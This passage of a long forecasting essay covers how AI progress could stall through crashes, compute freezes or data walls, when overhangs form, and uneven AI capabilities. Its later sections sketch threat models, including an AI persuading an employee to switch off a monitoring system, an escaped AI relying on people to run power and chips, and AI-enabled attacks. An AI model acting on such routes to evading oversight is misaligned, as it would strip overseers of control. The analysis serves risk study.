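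Unfinished sites are different because developers usually install the chips last, so a site may have buildings and power but none of its $34 billion of equipment. A buyer would have to pay for that equipment when rents were too low to justify it. Many of these sites could stand empty until the market recovered, and they would then allow faster growth than starting from scratch. They would still have some value while empty, because a grid connection can take years to get. Feeley expects most of what lenders recover from failed neoclouds to come from powered sites and connection rights, with the chips worth little more than old stock.

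### Who would buy them

Feeley thinks the buyers will be creditworthy companies that own power supplies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was able to borrow $40 billion for chips because of its rocket and satellite revenue. If a few such companies bought most of the failed sites, a crash would concentrate ownership of AI hardware while making it cheaper for everyone else to rent.

Governments could buy sites for defence or public research at a small fraction of the original cost. Gulf investment funds might also bid, unless they had lost heavily in the same crash. Chinese companies would find it harder to buy, because American export controls stop them from taking the best chips home. A government that wanted to keep dangerous AI work supervised would have a reason to watch these sales, because bankruptcy courts try to recover money for creditors and have no particular duty to ask what a buyer plans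 to train.

### From 3.55-fold growth to 1.4-fold

Nesov's forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* describes a milder case, in which spending stops rising but doesn't fall.

1. With costs rising 2.35-fold a year, the largest training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would fund unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.
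2. If the cost stays at $140 billion, growth in computing speed falls from 3.55-fold a year to the 1.4-fold that cheaper compute provides.
3. Between 2022 and 2028 the largest systems would have become about 2,000 times as fast. Another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4), until about 2050.

The forecast's growth rate is lower than the 2.0-fold in the table because it is for the largest single system. The world's stock of chips grows faster at first because new chips add to old ones.

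Commenters thought 1.4-fold a year was slightly too low. One estimated that chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and the performance of a given amount of silicon 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold. Another reached almost the same figure by comparison with the dot-com crash. The largest telecoms projects around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford three to four times as much per year. If AI spending recovered similarly, investment would grow about 1.1-fold a year, which gives 1.54-fold when multiplied by 1.4 for cheaper compute. At about 1.55-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

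The commenter who made the dot-com comparison expected a painful fall in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level, rather than steady growth at the average rate. Chip prices are also uncertain. If Nvidia and its suppliers gave up their profit margins, buyers might save up to 60% of a system's cost, but this one-time saving is worth less than three years of growth at the slow rate. But another commenter argued that chip makers who stop growing will also stop increasing their research budgets, and that hardware improvements could then almost cease.

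Nesov probably set the spending limit too low. Amazon alone expects to invest $220 billion this year, though that is spread over many sites and includes projects other than AI. But with costs rising 2.35-fold a year, even a limit five times as high would delay the slowdown by less than two years (ln 5 ÷ ln 2.35). The forecast depends more on whether AI revenue will keep rising fast enough to remove the limit, which Anthropic's growth in 2026 makes much more plausible than it was when Nesov wrote.

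### Would a crash buy time for safety?

A crash might reduce risk because compute would grow much more slowly, companies would have less reason to rush, and safety researchers could study systems that weren't changing every few months. However, the benefit would arrive late. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

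Safety work could shrink sooner than that. AI companies employ many safety researchers and pay them from the same revenue and investment as everyone else. Their work brings in little identifiable revenue unless customers or regulators insist on it, which matters to a struggling company. Safety research outside the companies depends heavily on wealthy technology donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose fortunes could fall with the market. Politicians might decide that AI had been a fad and lose interest even as capability continued to rise. But the industry would also have less money for lobbying, so new rules might meet weaker opposition.

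A crash might not slow AI developers much, mainly because a glut of compute would lower their costs. The glut would hurt cloud companies most, because they need years of rent to recover what they paid for their data centres. Developers can cut research spending at short notice, and they could keep selling existing models while they wait for investors to return.

The 2026 contracts weaken this argument, because a developer that must pay boom prices even for unused chips gains nothing when market rents fall. But if its customers leave, it can train on the idle chips at almost no extra cost, so it might train more after a crash, until it runs out of cash or renegotiates. Developers with few commitments, including new companies and universities, would gain most from cheap compute.

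A collapse in investment might also give some researchers more freedom. During a boom, investors and managers want products based on methods that already work. Without that pressure, more people could try new designs, and one of these might need far less compute or data. AlexNet, which started the current era of AI in 2012, came from a university group using two gaming graphics cards. Work on such a design would be much harder to supervise than today's giant training runs, and many groups could copy the design.

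But most new ideas fail, and many that work in small tests fail at scale. The boom has also funded plenty of research, including on unusual designs, so it isn't obvious that a field with less money would find more ideas that work. Cheap compute makes it more likely that progress would continue through a crash, but there is little evidence that progress would speed up.

### A crash in America, an opening for China

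A crash centred on American companies could change which country leads in AI. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how this might happen. American developers would cut staff, raise prices and turn from consumers to defence contracts, a more reliable source of income. Chinese developers, which draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, would keep offering cheap open models. Developing countries would build their services on these models, and the cost of switching would later discourage them from changing.

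The essay, from December 2025, assumed that language models were reaching a performance plateau. Progress in 2026 proved that wrong, but the argument about China depends only on a crash. It is stronger for the spread of AI through the world economy than for the most advanced systems, because the chips in American data centres would still be there after their owners went bankrupt. If China had a fifth as much compute as the United States and doubled it every year, while American compute grew 1.5-fold a year, China would need more than five years to catch up. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a short slump would matter much less than a long one.

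The response to a crash could be as dangerous as the crash. Chatham House expects that Washington might tighten export controls and that American companies would build more autonomous weapons and intelligence tools. If US officials saw the failure of an AI company as a gain for China, they could also pay for the next generation of models. Funding would then resume without investors' demand for profit, and probably with more secrecy.

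## Which stalls store up later progress

After some stalls, AI would climb at its old pace from wherever it had stopped. After others it would jump, because inputs that developers couldn't use during the stall had piled up into an overhang. An overhang requires three things:

1. A shortage, a ban or a missing idea blocks something that developers can't do without.
2. Other inputs keep improving or accumulating in the meantime.
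3. The block can lift quickly.

Without the first condition, developers use each improvement as it arrives, so nothing is left over. Without the second, they have nothing extra to use when the block lifts. If chip design, research and investment all stopped together for three years, developers would resume where they left off. Without the third, the stored inputs come into use slowly. Suppose a stall has stored up a 12-fold gain in effective compute. If the block lifts in a month, the next training run gets the whole gain. If it lifts evenly over five years, the stored gain raises effective compute by only about 1.6-fold a year (12^(1/5)) on top of normal growth.

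Zach Stein-Perlman proposed a similar test for a government cap on training compute in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). Rapid progress follows only if the cap suddenly ends or developers evade it, and if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. A policy that makes compute more expensive creates no such overhang.

### From spare hardware to a shortage of it

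The idea that a stall can store up later progress began with the case where hardware is ready before software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman about when human-level AI might arrive. If hardware is the obstacle, the first such AI will need the biggest computer its builders can afford, leaving little capacity for more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will be powerful enough years before anyone knows how to build the AI. Once someone does, they can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. A late breakthrough would therefore be more sudden than an early one.

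Sandberg and Shulman thought software was the more likely obstacle, because a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not made AI nearly a billion times better. Deep learning has since tied progress much more closely to hardware. By their argument, this should make a breakthrough less abrupt, because developers already use the largest systems they can afford.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) kept the original meaning of "overhang", which is that enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does. This can happen without a stall. If a language model reached human level, its training hardware could run millions of copies at once, as devrandom (2024) argued in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. In the debate about pausing AI, people also began to use the term for how quickly developers could scale up their largest training runs. *Taboo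 "compute overhang"* found the meanings so muddled that it recommended defining the term at every use or avoiding it.

Steve Newman applied the idea to the whole AI boom in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. The web held a vast amount of text, and most office work was done on computers. AI companies could therefore grow by diverting existing resources. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. His other figure, a doubling every seven months, would give about 170-fold, which is still enormous.

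That reserve is running down. Newman cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69% in 2027, which leaves little to take from phones and laptops. He says the overhang "may peter out over the next few years", so some of it remains. Epoch AI found that the leading developers still use only a minority of the world's AI compute, and they can bid for the rest. But a future jump will have to come mostly from inputs that build up during the stall.

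### How large a jump could three years store up?

Suppose developers train no new frontier models for three years, then spend as much on a training run as they did before. If compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, the same money buys 2.7 times as much compute (1.4³). If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, it rises 27-fold (3³). Together, the two gains multiply effective compute by 74.

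However, efficiency grows more slowly if experimental compute is frozen too. It reaches only about 4.3 times its starting level after three years (1 + 3 × ln 3), using Whitfill and colleagues' formula with β again set to 1. This shrinks the jump from 74-fold to 12-fold.

| Algorithms during the halt | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Jump in effective compute | Equivalent in normal progress |
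|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tripling every year | 2.7× | 27× | 74× | 19 months |
| Slow down for lack of experiments | 2.7× | 4.3× | 12× | 11 months |
| Stop improving | 2.7× | 1× | 2.7× | 4 to 5 months |

The last column assumes that effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, with training compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold. Over three years that would come to almost 3,400-fold, so even the largest jump in the table leaves developers well short of where they would have been without the stall.

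The size of the jump depends mainly on how much algorithms improve. If chips improved 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the jump after three years would be only 23% larger. But *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collected estimates of yearly gains at fixed compute in Alibaba's Qwen models, and these ranged from none to tenfold. Compounded over three years, that range runs from no gain to a thousandfold gain.

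The Chinese developer DeepSeek's work is some evidence that a chip shortage doesn't stop research on algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* notes that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But the most effective of DeepSeek's improvements work best at large scale. DeepSeek's chip supply was also smaller than its rivals' but not frozen, and it could learn from companies whose compute was still growing. The 12-fold jump therefore seems a better guess than the 74-fold one for a long halt in all AI compute.

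How much progress is stored up also depends on what the halt forbids. If developers can keep training models of the old size, each new model includes the latest algorithms, and users see those gains during the halt. Then only the 2.7-fold gain from cheaper chips is stored up, along with any algorithms that help only in larger runs.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay about pausing AI, estimated a much larger jump after a three-year pause, about 32,000-fold, by multiplying gains of 64 from chips, 64 from algorithms and 8 from higher spending. The commenter assumed that a dollar buys four times as much compute each year as the year before, which is nearly three times the measured rate. The point about spending is sounder. If companies' budgets doubled every year but couldn't be used during the pause, the 12-fold jump would become almost 100-fold.

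### Why an early freeze delays AI more than a late one

The AI Futures Model simulates how compute, researchers and automation drive AI progress. Runs in which training and experimental compute permanently stop growing on a chosen date give an idea of what a freeze would do while it lasts. The milestones are an automated coder, which can take over an AI company's programming, and superintelligence, which far surpasses people.

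| Growth in compute | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | more than 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A two-year difference in the starting date changes the delay from about nine years to one. The main reason is that a freeze stops growth in compute but leaves existing chips running. Researchers can run as many experiments the day after the freeze as the day before, and they fall behind only gradually, as they miss the growth they would have had.

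Under the model's assumptions, ten times as much experimental compute makes research 2.5 times as productive. Experimental compute grows two- to threefold a year, which multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55. Growth in human staff multiplies it by only 1.1 to 1.2 a year. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and a compute freeze eventually cuts algorithmic progress to about 30% of its normal speed.

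It takes years to fall that far. Over the first dozen years, algorithms improve at roughly half their normal speed on average. Training runs also stop growing, which removes the source of about half of all progress. Overall progress therefore runs at about a quarter of its normal speed, so three years of normal progress takes about twelve, and what would have arrived in 2030 arrives in 2039.

A freeze in 2029 extends the remaining work on an automated coder from 1.2 years to 2.2. The delay is limited because developers have had two more years to increase their compute, by a factor of four to nine, and with so little work left, the slowdown in research has little time to build up.

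The freeze has a bigger effect after that, because automated coders still need chips to test their ideas. In the model, adding coding labour can raise research effort by a factor of 15 at most. The climb to superintelligence then takes three times as long as it would with growing compute. The true difference could be larger, because the model leaves out the chance that AI might also speed up chip design without a freeze.

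Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* casts more doubt on whether fixed hardware would hold AI back at that stage. It argues that self-sustaining acceleration is plausible once AI can fully automate AI research. If that happens, a hardware freeze that starts late might not slow progress much either.

Lifting a freeze at that stage could have especially abrupt effects. A company with thousands of automated researchers that was short of chips could use new chips immediately, whereas a company of human researchers would first have to decide what to do with them.

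### What each stall would store up

| Stall | What piles up | What decays | How fast the block can lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | chips without a powered site, better algorithms | the value of stored chips | over years, site by site |
| Chip shortage | powered buildings, money, better algorithms | little, unless buyers give up | over 2 to 5 years as fabs open, or months after a blockade |
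| Data wall | compute that developers use for other work | little | months with a new method, years if AI needs new measurements |
| Investment collapse | unfinished sites, cheaper chip designs | research teams, suppliers' capacity | months for money, years for factories |
| Missing idea | compute, data and trained staff | investors' patience | weeks or months |

**Power.** Some chips are already waiting for electricity. *What if we run out of capacity?* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has complained that he lacks "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings with power. The world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if a year's chips sat in warehouses and then all started up together, the jump would equal one year of normal growth. A longer wait wouldn't add as much because buyers would cancel orders, since a chip stored for three years provides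 about a third as much compute per dollar as a new one. The jump could be larger if a government banned new data centres and then repealed the ban, because developers could prepare many sites before the repeal.

**Chips.** During a chip shortage, new algorithms and powered sites would accumulate, but developers would put them to use gradually, because new chip factories open one at a time and take months to reach full output. The main exception is a blockade of Taiwan that ends with its factories undamaged. Production could then restart with memory chips, buildings and two or three years of research already available.

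**Data.** Developers who hit a data wall can still use their chips for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or serving customers, so few chips sit idle. They could return those chips to pretraining within weeks if someone found a way for models to learn much more from the same text. If developers instead had to collect new data from laboratories or the physical world, progress would resume gradually, without a jump.

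**Money.** Contrary Research explains that lenders can often take control of a failed data-centre company's chips. Most of those chips would stay in use, so the overhang would consist mainly of stranded data centres and whatever improvements in chips and algorithms had survived the funding cuts. Investors could return within months, but they would find fewer researchers and smaller suppliers.

**Ideas.** The largest jump could follow a stall in which compute keeps growing but current methods can't turn it into some important ability. If the world's AI compute only doubled each year, it would still grow 32-fold in five years. A company that then found the missing idea could use chips from its ordinary products for a training run, without building anything new.

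This case depends on investors paying for more chips while capability isn't improving. They might do so if existing products kept earning money, and remembering 2026's revenue would encourage them to hope for that. If sales disappointed, a stall that began with a missing idea would become an investment collapse, and much less compute would be available when someone found the idea.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

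For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 detailed case studies. He found no good example of a clear trend that paused for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then grew rapidly back to the trend because some important input had improved in the meantime.

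The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a car with a jet engine first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Few people were trying to break the record, so the gap may also reflect a lack of interest.

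In the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, readers proposed aircraft carriers as another case. Treaties limited warships between the world wars while aircraft improved. By one commenter's weighted count, the United States then went from the equivalent of 7 large carriers to 61 in about four years. Heninger found the data on navies too unreliable to use, with some figures apparently wrong by a factor of ten. A surge in spending can also look like an overhang when no progress was stored up, and another commenter pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

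Two other graphs in Heninger's survey show progress speeding up after a slow period. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up with its old trend. The next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast periods as new designs replaced old ones. Heninger set these cases aside because he was interested in government bans, and these pauses came from difficulties in the technologies themselves. But a missing idea is that kind of difficulty, so his survey gives some reason to expect a jump after a breakthrough, even though it gives good reason to doubt one after a ban.

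One reader of the AI Impacts survey replied that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Video games paid for much of the early progress in graphics chips, but AI companies now buy most of the best chips and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, so a stall that cut their orders would also slow chip improvement. A cap on the largest training runs would slow it much less, because companies would still want chips to run existing models.

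### How long catching up would take

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects more generally that a halt weakens nearly every input. Chip makers would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and companies would stop building the tools that very large training runs need. Many of these steps have to happen in order, so catching up could take nearly as long as the progress would have taken without a halt. Heninger expects venture capital to return quickly after a halt but skilled people to return slowly, since they will have started other careers.

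Developers also learn from each increase in scale. Stein-Perlman points out that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the same team did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, talent and data that support further progress, and these would be missing after a halt.

These objections are strong for a long halt to the whole industry but weak for a narrow one. One commenter on the essay thought a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. Existing models are already valuable, so companies would keep improving algorithms and buying chips. A stall caused by a missing idea is narrower still, because it doesn't prevent anyone from working.

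### Why a jump is riskier than a climb

A jump can be dangerous even if it takes AI no further than steady progress would have. At the normal pace, a 74-fold gain in effective compute takes 19 months. Developers would release several models in that time, and researchers could look for faults in each one before the next arrived. After a halt, a single training run of a few months could produce the same gain. Stein-Perlman argues that time is most valuable just below the dangerous level, when researchers have more capable models to study and a clearer idea of what they face.

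Extra years with weaker models only partly make up for lost time with stronger ones, because some faults may not appear until models are more capable. How much of that time safety researchers lose depends on how fast the jump after a stall is. Suppose the last stretch before dangerous AI would have taken two years without a stall. If shortages of staff and equipment spread the jump over two years, researchers lose no time, but if the jump takes three months, they lose most of the two years.

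People outside the AI companies also need time. Software maintainers already fall behind when AI finds new flaws, and a sudden improvement in AI would give them no chance to work through the easier flaws first. A halt could also erase the leading company's advantage, so several developers would restart at about the same level, each with a reason to skip safety tests to get ahead.

Sandberg saw a further danger in a breakthrough that follows a long disappointment. Governments and companies have little reason to maintain expensive precautions against something that has repeatedly failed to happen. The stall with the greatest potential for a sudden jump would therefore also be the most likely to persuade people to stop preparing for one.

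## Stalls that stop some abilities and not others

A single score for AI capability works well while all of a model's abilities rise together. They have mostly risen together because developers were adding compute, data and better training methods at the same time. If one input ran short, the abilities that rely on it would fall behind. This table gives a rough guide.

| What the ability mostly depends on | Examples | What would hold it back |
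|---|---|---|
| Tasks a computer can check | mathematics, programming | a shortage of compute |
| Recorded examples | conversation, robot movements | a data wall |
| Long experience | running a project, knowing a workplace | slow feedback |
| Physical trials | laboratory work, repairs | too few robots and laboratories, or too little time |
| Perception | reading a chart, judging a distance | too few suitable images, or a missing idea |

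Most jobs draw on several of these, so a shortage of one input can keep AI out of a job it could otherwise mostly do.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues explain why narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, could accelerate while the broad ones that most paid work requires do not. Better algorithms improve both, but finding still better algorithms requires only narrow capabilities.

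In their model, algorithms keep accelerating without extra people or compute if:

**s + (r × n) > 1**

Each letter is an elasticity. The direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones is s, which is low when the remaining ideas are hard to find. The effect of narrow capability on discovery is r, and the effect of better algorithms on narrow capability is n. Broad capability doesn't appear. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition is:

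**s + (r × n) + b > 1**

Here b measures whether better algorithms are losing their effect on broad capability. It is negative if each new algorithm improves broad skills less than the one before, perhaps because those skills need data that nobody has collected.

Suppose s is 0.2, r is 0.5 and n is 2. The first sum is 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If b is −0.3, the second sum is 0.9, so broad capability keeps growing but at a falling rate.

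Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division between narrow and broad capabilities a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration could include much of mathematics and programming, and that progress there might eventually lead to progress in work that is harder to check. Broad skills also bring in the revenue that pays for chips and data, so if AI products stopped becoming more useful, the industry might struggle to fund the narrow acceleration.

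### Growth spurts

Even a narrow acceleration can slow down if AI improves only part of the training process. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, half of it in a part that AI can improve and half in a part that it can't. If AI makes the first part ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 units. Another tenfold improvement brings it to 50.5. However much AI improves the first part, the total never falls below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while, then slows until AI learns to improve the other part too.

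A spurt can also end because the part being improved reaches a natural limit. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new kinds of network.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In late 2026, models that could prove famous theorems still occasionally failed at simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 97% chance of being right each time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time.

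The test exaggerates how often models fail in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. But it is good evidence that the failures are mostly in visual perception. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Models don't lag behind people on every visual task, though. *FlowBench* (2026) asked about distances and positions in real images. On questions about whether objects lay within a set distance, people were right 71% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 86%. But people did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes. These comparisons are only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

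### Persuasion in experiments and elections

Persuasion has no quick automatic verifier, yet AI has become very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people argue for British policies in almost 19,000 text conversations. AI shifted agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite debaters and 7 for professional canvassers. It also raised more than three times as much in real charity donations as the canvassers did.

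Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. So models could largely get this skill from pretraining, by knowing many facts and writing quickly.

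AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 13 points to 2 after 5 to 10 months, and its effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

Persuasion is much harder when people haven't agreed to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The two studies are compatible, since AI is persuasive once it has someone's attention but may rarely have the chance to persuade in ordinary use.

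In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections. One campaign texted voters with AI chatbots, and 1.7% replied. Of those, 10 to 20% kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand people contacted. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who did worse than the polls predicted. Election results have too many causes for this to show that the advertisements did nothing, but it does rule out an overwhelming effect. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to see whether AI's success in tests carries over to work that is hard to score, and so far that success has carried over poorly.

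### Robots

Robots were further behind. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on real robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. The three general-purpose models, which included GPT-6 Astra, did about as well as the five built for robotics. But no system completed more than 13% of tasks in any category. Success fell from 31% on the easiest tasks to 0.4% on the hardest.

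Human demonstrations made a large difference for robot arms. After training on 100 demonstrations of each task, the best robotics model completed 84% of its trials with one type of robot arm and 94% with a pair of arms. None of the models completed any of the five tasks with a walking humanoid, even after the same number of demonstrations.

The robotics company Figure reports a similar dependence on data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026) adds that performance rose predictably as the company added more of this data. Figure's own results therefore suggest that robotics has a scaling law like that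 of language models, but it lacks a ready-made source of training data comparable to the web.

### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better over months by remembering what went wrong, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it learns on a job has to fit into notes, saved code or the text it is working from. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of this kind of learning. Each model practises ten tasks five times each with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested with new rooms, lighting and task details.

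Models can already correct themselves within a single task. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed some of a simulated robot's controls without explaining the change. GPT-6 Astra still picked up the object in four of eight scenes, all of which it had managed with normal controls. In one of them it wrote that it had mixed up forward and back. But its success rate fell when it was given a demonstration of a task beforehand, from 23% to 18% with pictures and to 13% with a written description.

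Neither test provides much evidence about learning over months. Running more copies of a model wouldn't speed this learning up much, because each round of training has to wait for the projects to finish. Twenty rounds on six-month projects would take ten years. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic, and think developers may get past a shortage of data fairly smoothly by training models on the models' own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. That seems most plausible for jobs that developers can simulate faster than real time.

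### Strong at code and mathematics, weak in judgement

A data wall could produce AI that keeps improving at tasks whose results can be checked but remains poor at judging what is worth doing. This would do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal group or a government can supply that judgement itself. People would choose the target and timing of an attack, and AI would find the software flaw or, perhaps, break the encryption.

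The compute for such attacks would also get cheaper, at least fourfold a year by Genewein and colleagues' estimate, even if investment stopped growing.

A system that programs well but has poor judgement is less likely to escape human control by carrying out a secret plan for months, since a single misjudgement could expose it. But accidents become more likely if companies trust it with important systems because it programs well, and thousands of copies could make the same bad decision on the same day.

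This weakness may not last, because AI research relies heavily on code and mathematics. If judgement is poor because current training methods are poor, a narrow acceleration could lead to better methods. But choosing which research to pursue also takes judgement, and the research agents tested in 2026 were bad at it. AI may be unable to improve this part of research, in which case the acceleration would be temporary.

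### Strong at persuasion, weak at long plans

A compute wall could make it too expensive to train models on tasks that take weeks, while leaving them excellent at conversation, which relies more on pretraining. Fraud would be an obvious danger, because a fraudster only needs a victim to believe something until the money has moved. Political influence would depend on who had an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions their models argue for.

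*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction protects people only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to.

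AI with this profile would be unlikely to run a long campaign or develop a weapon by itself, but it could get help from people who can plan. It would have to convince an employee only once to switch off a monitoring system, whereas a change in political opinion has to last until election day. The donation experiment shows that AI can prompt an immediate action, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is far easier than betraying an employer. Requiring two people to approve switching off a monitoring system would make this harder.

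Persuasion doesn't directly improve algorithms, so a system that excelled at it would be less able to fix its own weakness than one that excelled at code.

### Strong in digital work, weak in the physical world

If robots stayed clumsy because there were too few recorded movements and physical trials to train them on, AI could still do most of what a person does at a computer. It could attack the software that runs hospitals or power grids, steal money, and carry out long plans online. It could also pay people to do physical work, and they might not know what the work was for. A weapon that takes skilled laboratory work would be harder to make, since someone with the right skills would have to agree to help or be tricked into it.

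The least likely outcome is a takeover in which AI no longer needs people. A system that had escaped control would still depend on people to run power stations, replace failed chips and build new ones. It would have a strong reason to keep enough people alive and cooperative, and they would have some chance to cut it off. They might not take that chance if it controlled their income or they didn't know what they were maintaining.

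AI research could reduce this weakness by finding ways for models to learn from fewer trials. GPT-6 Astra has already improved a program that plays the piano with simulated robot hands by testing it repeatedly. But real objects break and slip in ways that simulators don't reproduce, and building millions of robots would take years even with perfect software.

### Do the gaps close together?

These profiles might never appear if general improvements in AI keep removing its weaknesses. For example, Zhang and colleagues had language models control simulated robots on 42 tasks, with no extra training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of its trials, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed 22.5%, more than any of 40 models built for robots. Everyday reasoning has improved too. SimpleBench, a test of common sense and trick questions, used to be advertised as one where ordinary people beat every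 model. That claim has been crossed out, although the human score of 83.7% comes from only nine people.

In the robot test, Astra did best on tasks that depend on understanding an instruction, but it completed only 4% of those that need precision, compared with 20% for the best robotics model. When Zhang and colleagues moved to real robots, they had to stop because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment. AI had progressed much further in understanding tasks than in carrying them out. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models that did well with one kind of robot often did poorly with another.

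The evidence that gaps close at the same time also comes from years when compute, data and investment were all growing, so it can't show what would happen if one of them stopped. Astra's gains came with a new generation of model, whereas a developer that has hit a data wall might be able to add only more training on checkable tasks. In the small experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics sometimes improved other skills and sometimes made them worse.

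Poor judgement therefore seems likely to be fixed sooner than clumsiness. A better training method could spread to every copy of a model within months, but robots would still need data from the physical world, and someone would have to build them.
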